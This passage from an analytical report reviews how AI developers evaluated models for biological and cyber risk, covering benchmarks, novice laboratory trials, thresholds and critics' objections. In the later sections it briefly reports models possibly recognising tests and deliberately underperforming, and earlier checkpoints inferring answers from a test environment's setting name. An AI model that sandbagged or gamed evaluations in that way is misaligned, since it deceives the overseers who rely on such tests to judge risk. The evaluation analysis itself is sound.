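Each ProtocolQA question describes a laboratory procedure with an error or a missing detail, and the model has to choose the right correction from a list. Righetti thought this was somewhat easier than real laboratory work, mainly because of the list. A clear failure would therefore have been solid evidence that the model could not help a novice much.

The final version of o1-preview scored 81%, about two questions better than the average for the experts, who had been allowed to search the web. OpenAI mentioned the 81% in its text but left out the experts' score, so readers could not tell that the model had matched them. OpenAI also did not make clear whether o1-preview could use the web. If it could not, someone using it alongside a search engine might score even higher.

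Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* also questions the first premise. The errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, and a real attacker could look up the correct version of a published procedure. Someone who can't spot a planted error may still be able to follow correct instructions. If so, even a low score would have been weaker evidence than Righetti allowed.

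OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024) presented a harder version of the test, which used the same 108 questions without the answer options. OpenAI had given this version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42% and the consensus answer 57% (OpenAI's later card for o3 gives 54%). All of OpenAI's models scored below both, including o1-preview, which had kept up with experts when it could pick from a list of answers.

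This was the best evidence OpenAI had published for its claim about novices. Open-ended questions are more realistic than multiple-choice ones, since people whose experiments fail aren't given a list of possible causes. They also remove the help that answer options provide. When the US AI Safety Institute removed the options from 200 questions about DNA and protein sequences, o1 and most of the other models it tested did worse, although some of o1's wrong answers were off by only one.

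However, the harder test is less suitable for ruling out that a model could coach a beginner in laboratory work. The median scientist scored only 42% and could presumably still teach a beginner. If so, coaching doesn't require a high score, and a model that scores below 42% might still be useful as a coach.

BioLP-Bench, which also asks for written corrections to faulty procedures, gave a less reassuring result, with o1-preview scoring 36% and experts averaging 38.4%. Righetti had cited almost the same figures as a sign that the model essentially matched experts, while OpenAI described its models as slightly underperforming them. Both descriptions are fair, but with a gap of about two points, the model did not clearly fail the test.

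### The tacit knowledge test

OpenAI created the second test with Gryphon Scientific, a company with expertise in dangerous biological agents. Some questions cover details that can be learned only by knowing people in the field or tracking down researchers who wrote papers. Others cover problems known only to people who have tried the procedure. Righetti thought a clear failure could be decent evidence that a model would not help a novice much, but he could not judge the test's difficulty because the companies had published no sample questions.

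Righetti also could not tell whether o1-preview had failed, because OpenAI gave no expert score. Even a score of 69% may be close to the best anyone can achieve if some of the questions are faulty. He pointed out that only 74% of the answers in one popular set of graduate-level science questions were uncontroversially correct, and that only 43% of the virology questions in another set were free of errors. An average could also hide a very high score on one pathogen and a low score on another.

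OpenAI supplied the missing figures in December. The median expert scored 57%, and the experts' consensus answer scored 80%. Every model tested beat the median, including o1-preview, which still scored below the consensus. Righetti's suspicion was therefore largely correct. The comparison with the median expert seems more relevant to OpenAI's claim, because a novice who could consult even one typical expert at any time would have a good deal of help.

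Still, a good score on this test is not much of a sign of danger, because GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated low risk, also beat the median expert by about ten points. OpenAI had written that o1-preview without safety training beat GPT-4o by a non-trivial margin, but the margin was 2.4 points, and with safety training o1-preview scored the same as GPT-4o.

### Cloning Scenarios

The third test has multi-step problems about copying and combining pieces of DNA, such as how long the resulting strand will be. This is the only one of the three tests on which o1-preview was clearly worse than experts. Without safety training, it got 13 of the 33 questions right (39.4%), about halfway between random guessing (20%) and the experts (60%). With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 25% to 56%, but all of it is below the experts' score. FutureHouse also believed its experts could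 have done better if they had tried harder.

Righetti mainly objected that this failure is weak evidence about the danger. FutureHouse wrote the questions to test whether models can help professional biologists with new research. Some are probably harder than the work needed to make certain viruses, and some biological and chemical threats involve no cloning. The test also has little to do with troubleshooting lab work. It was the only test that o1-preview clearly failed, and failing any of the others would have been more informative.

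He also had three complaints about elicitation:

- The experts used specialised DNA software, which o1-preview did not have.
- The experts spent 10 to 60 minutes on each question and broke it into smaller problems, but o1-preview had to give its answer in one go.
- OpenAI tested the model alone, while the threat it wanted to rule out was a novice working with the model.

Some evidence supported the third complaint. In an earlier OpenAI test with long written biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. According to the o1-preview card, GPT-4o by itself scored about 0% on what seems to be the same test. Righetti conceded that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the grading in between. If it had not, the model's own score was a very poor guide to how much it could help a person.

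The complaint about one-shot answers is only partly right, because OpenAI used voting over 32 answers, which usually improves a score. But OpenAI did not let the model work through a problem in stages with someone checking each step.

The US AI Safety Institute had already tried giving models the kind of software Righetti was asking for. Its pilot study, about a month after the card came out, gave o1-preview and other models a set of tools that included DNA software. By Righetti's account, the tools helped with a different biology task but had "no clear effect" on cloning, where some models did slightly worse. This counts against his complaint, and he deserves credit for reporting it. He replied that it can take months to find a good set-up, which is often true but could be said of any negative result.

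Later tests by the institute partly supported him. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that tools enabled a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. In their December report on o1, the successor to o1-preview, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again found that tools made only a marginal difference to cloning. But when the American testers took the most common of 20 answers, o1 with tools matched the experts. They tested an early checkpoint that had trouble using its basic set of tools, and thought that tools made for the task might do better.

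The o1 result shows that the gap OpenAI measured in September was not a safe margin, since the next model in the series closed it three months later in a better set-up. It does not prove that o1-preview could have reached 60%. OpenAI had used voting without tools, whereas US AISI and UK AISI charted results with both, for o1 and for the models they compared it with, including o1-preview. They reported a match with the experts only for o1 in their written findings.

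OpenAI's card contains a more striking example of how much the set-up can matter. The company gave its models a browser or other software and asked them to do three routine computer tasks for a laboratory. o1-preview looked up a genetic sequence in a public database in all ten runs with one scaffold, but in none of the ten with another. It almost never completed the other two tasks with either scaffold, and OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet automate such work.

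OpenAI's December card no longer listed Cloning Scenarios among its biology tests. *LABBench2* (2026) introduces a successor to the benchmark and reports that models have since surpassed human level on the original questions, but it repeats a warning about how the human scores were obtained.

### What Righetti concluded

Righetti wrote that he could not tell from these tests whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and that he did not know whether OpenAI could. He did not say the model was dangerous or dispute that it deserved at least a medium rating. He praised OpenAI for publishing enough detail to make his criticism possible, which other companies often did not do.

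Even with inconclusive tests, readers had decent reasons in 2024 to believe OpenAI. Laboratory work takes practice, and a chatbot that communicates in text can't see that someone is holding a pipette incorrectly. But if OpenAI was relying on this general argument about laboratory work, its three tests added very little to it.

Another result in the card points against OpenAI's claim that practical skill was the obstacle. OpenAI had 44 biology experts compare the models' answers to questions about biological threats with answers written by human experts. The reviewers judged o1-preview's instructions easier to carry out in a laboratory 74% of the time. Nobody carried out the instructions, so this doesn't prove that the model could coach a novice.

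Some readers questioned whether the tests were worth arguing over. The researcher who created BioLP-Bench commented that tests that should measure similar things gave inconsistent results. GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48%, but on BioLP-Bench they scored 17% and 7.1%. He suspected that the tests might not measure what people thought they did. A reply pointed out that experts and o1-preview both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-Bench, so BioLP-Bench might simply be harder. He was not convinced that the two groups of experts were comparable, because he had used graduate students while FutureHouse had used scientists with PhD-level training.

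If he is right, the test measures the wrong thing, so OpenAI can't infer safety from a low score and a critic can't infer much from a high one. This does little to weaken Righetti's argument, which only needed the tests to be inconclusive. It would be a much bigger problem for anyone who cited the 81% as proof that o1-preview could coach a novice.

Another commenter thought gene cloning was not very hard and a beginner could find most of the troubleshooting advice on YouTube. That would help OpenAI's case, since a model provides no uplift if it only repeats what people can already find. But it would also mean that laboratory skills are less of an obstacle than OpenAI had said.

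Righetti suggested that OpenAI could have estimated how much its models' scores might rise as people found better ways to use them. Anthropic had made a similar estimate for Claude 3, giving a 30% chance that the model would cross a warning line within three months. Righetti originally described that line as the threshold for stronger safeguards, but corrected the description after a reader pointed out that crossing it would only require Anthropic to build harder tests.

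OpenAI's December card addressed two of his complaints, whether or not he had prompted the changes. It included expert scores and replaced the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA with open questions. The card did not establish how well a novice would do with the model's help. The US institute thought its own multiple-choice tests of o1 left the same question open. It was still uncertain how the model's abilities would translate into real-world risk, and recommended studies in which people carry out practical tasks in a laboratory.

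### The Los Alamos study

OpenAI was already preparing such a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. OpenAI (2024) announced it in July, two months before releasing o1-preview. Experts and novices were to do standard, harmless laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, which would be able to see and hear them. In the o1-preview card, OpenAI said that this work was still under way and that it had used ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios as an early indicator, but it shared no preliminary results.

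*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be the promised study, came out in December 2025, 15 months after o1-preview's release. It describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and the other five also had ChatGPT with o1, so the study did not test o1-preview, and it did not include a group of experts. The researchers had tried a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, but volunteers found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none.

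The participants had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. These are the results:

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with o1 did better on every measure, but the study is far too small to show that o1 was the reason. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike. Some participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

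Romero-Severson and colleagues were careful to say only that their results were consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, a short summary from July 2025, described the findings less carefully, as showing ways AI can improve novices' ability to carry out complex experiments, and did not mention that there were only ten participants.

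Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that a study like this takes weeks to months and consider it impractical to repeat for every new model. They propose running one or more large studies to find out where AI helps people, then using the results to build a test that developers can run on each new model. It would be unreasonable to blame OpenAI for not delaying o1-preview by more than a year to wait for its laboratory study, but it is fair to criticize the company for stating the answer as fact before the results were known.

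Even so, OpenAI's verdict may well have been right. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a trial with 153 novices in which even mid-2025 AI models gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure.

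## Biology verdicts since 2025

In spring 2025, AI models beat virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio had designed to be hard for experts. The test covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and SecureBio tried to write questions whose answers are not on the internet. Experts who could search the web averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Luca Righetti, who had criticised the o1-preview tests, wrote for METR (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94% of the experts.

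TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virtually every model had outperformed PhD-level virologists. The headline overstates the result, because the models answered written questions and did no laboratory work. But Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine that models used to have theoretical knowledge and were now acquiring "a concerning amount of practical knowledge".

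Developers were running out of biology tests that their models clearly failed, so they and their critics now disagreed mainly about what a high score meant.

### Three verdicts from spring 2025

OpenAI rated o3 below its High threshold in April 2025 while calling its models "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. It had used the same phrase in the earlier card for its deep research tool, and expected its models to reach the threshold soon. Two of the four tests in the o3 card could hardly support a verdict either way. On long-form questions about the five stages of creating a threat, the versions of o3 and o4-mini without refusals scored above 20% at every stage, and OpenAI noted that the test was reaching saturation. On 350 virology questions, every model beat the human average of 40%. That included GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated low risk in 2024, so beating the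 average is little help in judging whether o3 is dangerous.

The open-ended questions about faulty protocols were more useful to OpenAI. The version of o3 with a browser and without refusals beat the median scientist, but every other version scored below the median. OpenAI could have argued that o3 was mostly still worse than a typical scientist at working out why an experiment had failed, and would therefore make a poor coach. That argument would have been debatable, but OpenAI did not make it in the card.

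Google DeepMind's reason for its verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro was that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", but it gave little evidence for this. It published scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. It also mentioned open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from the model, but didn't give the results. Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model helps someone through a stage of a project, so the verdict probably rested on the unpublished red-teaming results. Readers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger.

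In its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain biological weapons, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution. It wrote that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern". Anthropic had run about ten kinds of biology test, far more than the other two companies. But Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the card mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

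Anthropic's later post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) strengthens this objection. It describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People with access to the Claude 4 models, "especially Claude Opus 4", scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than people with only the internet. Sonnet 4 therefore seems to have helped too, though less than Opus 4. Anthropic may have had a good reason to draw the line between the two models, but the card does not give it.

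Anthropic also changed its account of LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse benchmark collection that includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. In its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it called its LAB-Bench evaluation saturated and said it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on LAB-Bench and did not mention the earlier statement. Stein-Perlman, who noticed this, allows that some such changes may be justified. This one needed an explanation, because Anthropic should not have treated the benchmark as reassuring in May after rejecting it as a rule-out evaluation in February.

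### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

In June 2025, Epoch AI examined what eight developers had published about their biology tests. It found that benchmarks, by which it meant questions with fixed answers that a program can grade, made up four of Anthropic's ten evaluations (40%), two of OpenAI's four (50%) and four of Google DeepMind's five (80%). These numbers are very small, and they depend on how evaluations are counted, since Epoch treated four parts of LAB-Bench as one evaluation.

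In early 2023, models mostly scored below experts on the published benchmarks, but by mid-2025 they clearly outscored experts on most of them and were approaching perfect scores. Epoch considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common benchmarks because it targets practical knowledge relevant to making animal viruses. The others cover general laboratory work or resemble a science quiz.

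Epoch thought Anthropic was wrong to call the virology test saturated, because the best score was still only 43.8%. The disagreement is partly about what "saturated" means. Epoch meant that the test still had plenty of room to measure improvement. But Anthropic was using the test to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, and it can't show that once the model scores twice as high as specialists.

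The remaining evaluations were harder to judge because the companies described them only briefly. Epoch accepted that some details could help an attacker, but did not accept that this explained every omission. The range of possible scores, the elicitation methods and the red-teamers' qualifications are usually harmless to publish. For example, OpenAI did not say whether the people who red-teamed o3's biological safeguards were experts. Anthropic was the only one of the eight companies to give a specific risk threshold for individual tests.

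The reports also differed greatly in length. Anthropic's biology section grew from several paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4, while OpenAI's section for o3 was shorter than the one for o1. Meta said it had run biology evaluations on Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Epoch found no published biology evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The closest was a draft policy in which xAI said it had "examined utilizing" four tests.

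These gaps make it harder to rank the companies by how much criticism they attract. Critics could attack Anthropic's thresholds because it published them, but they can't find contradictions in what a developer says if it publishes nothing.

### The fivefold threshold

Epoch found its strangest example in Anthropic's planning trial. Anthropic wrote that a total uplift of five times would mean significant additional risk. It defined total uplift as a multiple of the score that people achieved with the internet alone:

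total uplift = score with the model / score with the internet alone

The internet-only group scored 25%. If a perfect plan scores 100%, the highest possible uplift is four times, so no model could reach the fivefold threshold.

The card also gave the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Epoch guessed that this was the difference between the two scores divided by the score with the model. A fivefold uplift would then give 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, which matches the card. But with a 25% baseline, even a perfect plan would have a raw uplift of only 0.75, below the threshold.

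The fivefold threshold would make sense if a plan could score more than 100%, as Epoch acknowledged, but the card did not state the range. Alternatively, Anthropic may have chosen the multiple before it knew how well the control group, which had only the internet, would do. If that group had scored 10%, a score of 50% with the model would have been enough. Once the control group scores more than 20%, a fivefold uplift is impossible on a scale that stops at 100%. A threshold set as a multiple of the control group's score therefore becomes harder to reach as that score rises, even if the plans written with the model are as dangerous as before.

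Stein-Perlman called the threshold absurd, which is fair if scores cannot exceed 100%. It did little harm for Opus 4, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 anyway. It matters more for Sonnet 4, because scoring below a threshold that no model can reach is not evidence of safety.

### Why written tests may overstate the danger

While critics such as Stein-Perlman complained that developers explained away alarming scores, others thought the scores were less alarming than they looked. They argued mainly that making a biological weapon takes physical skill, which people acquire by practice and which a written test can't measure. Anthropic's planning trial didn't measure it either, because it ended with a document. Making a weapon also takes a well-equipped laboratory and materials that are hard to obtain without attracting attention.

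Epoch thought these objections had some merit but were not decisive. Virologists who discuss the risks do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. Epoch concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But the tests made the danger plausible, so Epoch considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified.

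Some developers now state the limits of these tests themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks its model among the best on the Virology Capabilities Test, but says the test does not directly assess laboratory work or how much a model improves a user's experiments. This caveat is accurate, but it applies to low scores as well as high ones.

### What novices did in the laboratory

Three hands-on trials published in 2025 and 2026 compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet.

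| Trial | Participants | AI model | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, run in 2024 | 8 | A version of Claude | Did surprisingly well | No evidence of uplift |
| Los Alamos, published in December 2025 | 10 | ChatGPT with o1 | 1 of 5 finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 finished on the first attempt |
| Active Site, run in summer 2025 | 153 | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 5 of 76 finished the main tasks | 4 of 77 finished the main tasks |

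The first two trials were too small to show whether the models helped, and their tasks were too easy. If most people can finish without AI, AI can make little difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged this about the Los Alamos trial. Their paper also miscounts how many people in the internet group had finished by the second attempt. It gives three out of five, but one person finished on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two. With the corrected figure, the AI group leads by four to two.

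The third trial is much better evidence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were told what to produce but not how, and could try as often as they liked. The five harmless tasks together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use o3, Gemini 2.5, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and other models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. The researchers who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

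The main measure was whether someone completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time.

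Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the interval is also consistent with no benefit.

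So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so low use alone does not explain their results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes with DNA sequences.

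The trial supports the view that written tests overstated what AI could do for novices in mid-2025. It is the best available check on the three spring verdicts because participants could use the models those verdicts covered. It makes OpenAI's and DeepMind's conclusions look more plausible than their system cards did, though it can't separate the effects of individual models, and neither company had the results when it decided. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4, because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out a significant benefit, and the trial can't rule one out either.

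More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Anthropic had been similarly surprised by its control group in 2024. The cell-growing result counts against the sceptics, because hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people assumed, at least for basic tasks.

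The trial may also be a poor guide to newer models. AI seems to help novices far more with computer work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. Since mistakes about DNA sequences were one of the main weaknesses of the 2025 models, better models could help with the task on which most participants got stuck. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out, but might have more than eight weeks and more motivation than the participants.

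### From the lower threshold to the upper one

OpenAI changed its position in July 2025, three months after releasing o3. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. By that standard, a model "on the cusp" of helping novices would probably have counted as High too.

Developers have since applied the lower threshold widely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in biology, including the cheapest. Anthropic now calls its lower threshold CB-1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose skills are needed to develop a new one. Developers still publish rule-outs, mostly for the upper thresholds.

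| Date | Model | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1 | Below CB-2, "a much less clear judgment" than before | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1 | Below CB-2 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 | Below CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High | Below Critical | Mowshowitz, quoting OpenAI |

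The question about Sonnet 4 still applies to Anthropic's smaller models. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but this time it said it was uncertain how limited that help was. Google DeepMind was similarly cautious in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, calling its figures for potential harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical or experimental data.

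The three laboratory trials are of little use for the upper thresholds because all their participants were novices. For those thresholds, developers need to test what a model adds to an expert's work or can do by itself, but the older tests are too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 48.4% on 156 questions about failed experiments, or 63.5% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. OpenAI had set its threshold for High at 36.4%, the score of an 80th-percentile expert. It thinks the test may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it.

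To assess Critical capability, OpenAI used four tests in which the model had to predict the results of biological experiments, three of them based on unpublished data. Astra missed all four thresholds. It came closest on a test about viral shells used in gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On a test about how viruses enter cells, it scored 0.42 against 0.75. OpenAI also reported scores for a helpful-only version on several tests, including 0.45 on the cell-entry test.

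This is a clearer argument than the one for o3. OpenAI says what score would count as a warning, and for a test on protein function it openly states the first premise of a rule-out, that failure should be reassuring. The task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably can't do the harder job. The thresholds are still largely a matter of judgement. OpenAI based them mainly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it wrote that setting a threshold was difficult for three of the tests.

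A fifth test shows how a low score can mislead. The model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that there was always exactly one. Astra scored 0.0%, down from 7.6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking one protein at random would presumably score about 20%, so the zero probably reflects how Astra answered more than what it knew. OpenAI retired the test partly because some earlier checkpoints had worked out from the name of a setting in the test environment that there was only one correct answer.

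OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6.2 two months later only partly convinced Mowshowitz. He noted that scores had fallen slightly on the tests for a High rating and risen slightly on those for Critical. He thought the models probably did not deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he was not confident, partly because they might recognise the tests and deliberately underperform.

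## Cyber verdicts before release and what the models did afterwards

Hacking is easier to test than biology. A tester can let a model attack a program on an isolated computer without endangering anyone, and can usually tell at once whether the attack worked. After a release, security researchers try the same model on real software and publish what they find, so outsiders can compare the developer's verdict with what the model did a few weeks later, although a later success does not always mean the verdict was wrong.

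### What the tests and thresholds ask for

Until spring 2025, OpenAI measured hacking ability mainly with Capture the Flag challenges. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from early that year, explained how these differ from real attacks. The contestant has one well-defined task, a hint about how to approach it and little to fear from defenders, and knows that a flaw exists. A real attacker has to work out which flaws matter, combine several of them over a long period and avoid detection.

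Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, resemble real attacks more closely because the model gets only a goal and has to plan and carry out every step. They are still easier than real networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company's ranges do not yet represent a well-defended target and contain fewer distractions than a network people have used.

Both kinds of test are therefore better at ruling an ability out than at proving it, and OpenAI now treats high scores as necessary but not sufficient for rating a model as dangerous.

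A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a large scale. It can do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model reaches the much higher Critical threshold if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and execute new attack strategies when given only a general goal.

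Google DeepMind has a "critical capability level" and a lower alert threshold. A model passes the alert threshold when the company thinks versions from the next few months could reach the critical level. In its card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic named two sets of network challenges as its "key indicators for catastrophic risk".

These definitions describe what a model could do in the world, but the tests produce percentages, so someone has to decide which score indicates which ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging. In spring 2025, the companies mostly matched scores to abilities without telling readers how.

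### Three contested verdicts

Deep Research is an OpenAI tool that browses the web and writes reports. It runs on an early version of o3 and was the first model that OpenAI rated medium for cybersecurity. Its predecessor, o1, had not reached the medium threshold, according to OpenAI's o1 system card. The table shows the share of challenges that each model solved within 12 attempts.

| Model | High-school | Collegiate | Professional | Verdict |
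|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% | Below medium |
| Deep Research without browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| Deep Research with browsing | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |
| o3 without browsing | 89% | 68% | 59% | Below High |

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman objected that Deep Research had scored 70% on the professional challenges without using the internet, and that OpenAI had not said what score would indicate danger. According to the card's text, however, the released model scored 70% with browsing and 47% without it. Stein-Perlman may have meant a research version without safety training, whose scores OpenAI gave only in a chart.

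The difference matters because the model often found solutions online. When OpenAI removed those runs, the single-attempt success rate on professional challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7%. That was within the margin of error of the rate without browsing, so browsing probably added little to the model's actual hacking ability. The corrected rate may be somewhat too low, since the model might have solved some of those challenges without that help.

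Even with the lower score, Stein-Perlman's main objection holds. OpenAI wrote that no version met its high threshold, even on its most generous estimate, which included runs where the model had looked up the answers. Readers can infer that a score of 70% was not enough, but not how much higher the threshold was or why a model just below it would be safe. OpenAI's better argument was that a CTF challenge covers only a small part of a real operation, but this would apply equally to a model that scored 100%.

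The verdict was probably right. About two months later, the finished o3 failed on both of OpenAI's first simulated networks. OpenAI ran the harder one, a small online shop, 30 times in each setting and included a helpful-only version, so refusals do not explain the failure. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. According to OpenAI, Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

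Google DeepMind reached a more cautious verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model struggled with most of DeepMind's hard challenges, which it considered representative of real-world scenarios. But the model apparently solved 4 of the 12 hardest, enough to pass the alert threshold. DeepMind said little about its elicitation, except that it did not allow internet access. With so few challenges, a moderately better scaffold could have changed the result a great deal, because three more solutions would have taken the model past half. The alert was a sensible response, but DeepMind stated no threshold for the critical level, so readers could not tell how close to it the model was.

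Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4 had the weakest published support. One of its two key indicators was a set of four network challenges. Opus 4 solved the only easy one and one of the three medium ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none. The other was the set of three simulated networks for which Anthropic gave no scores, only "generally higher performance" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed two of them, so Opus 4 presumably passed at least two, which is not a clear failure.

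Anthropic did clearly explain why failure on another test, which involved breaking into individual programs, should be reassuring. It argued that consistent success there was probably a minimum requirement for helping with real operations, because real systems are more complex and change quickly. Anthropic needed a similar argument for the simulated networks, which it had called a key indicator. Without one, readers can't check its conclusion that Opus 4 lacked dangerous cyber abilities, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

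### An unknown flaw in Linux

A later success counts against a pre-release verdict if people used the same model, the model showed the ability described in the threshold, and a real attacker could have supplied the expert work and software they added.

On 22 May 2025, five weeks after OpenAI released o3, the security researcher Sean Heelan announced that the model had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Heelan had been checking a part of the kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found one flaw there by hand and wanted to see whether AI models could also find that flaw (Heelan, 2025, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*).

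He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code and told it what type of flaw to look for. It found the known flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3 of 100 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. When he gave o3 about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw in 1 of 100 runs, but another of its reports described a similar flaw that he had not known about. He used no scaffold and gave the model no tools.

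Heelan's discovery doesn't count against OpenAI's decision to place o3 below High, because o3 did not show the ability that the High threshold describes. It reported a flaw without developing a working attack, and it did not automate the search. The 100 runs are well within an attacker's means, but an expert chose the code, specified the type of flaw and read through the reports. Heelan estimated that about one report was useful for every 50 that were not. He wrote that the machines were not about to replace expert researchers but could make them much more productive.

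The discovery does expose a limit of OpenAI's test, since 12 attempts would usually miss a flaw that the model finds in 1% of runs. It also qualifies Pattern Labs' judgement that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, because a model can be much more useful to an expert. An expert can pick out one good report among 50 bad ones, whereas a less skilled person might give up or waste weeks on the bad ones.

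### GPT-5 in XBOW's system

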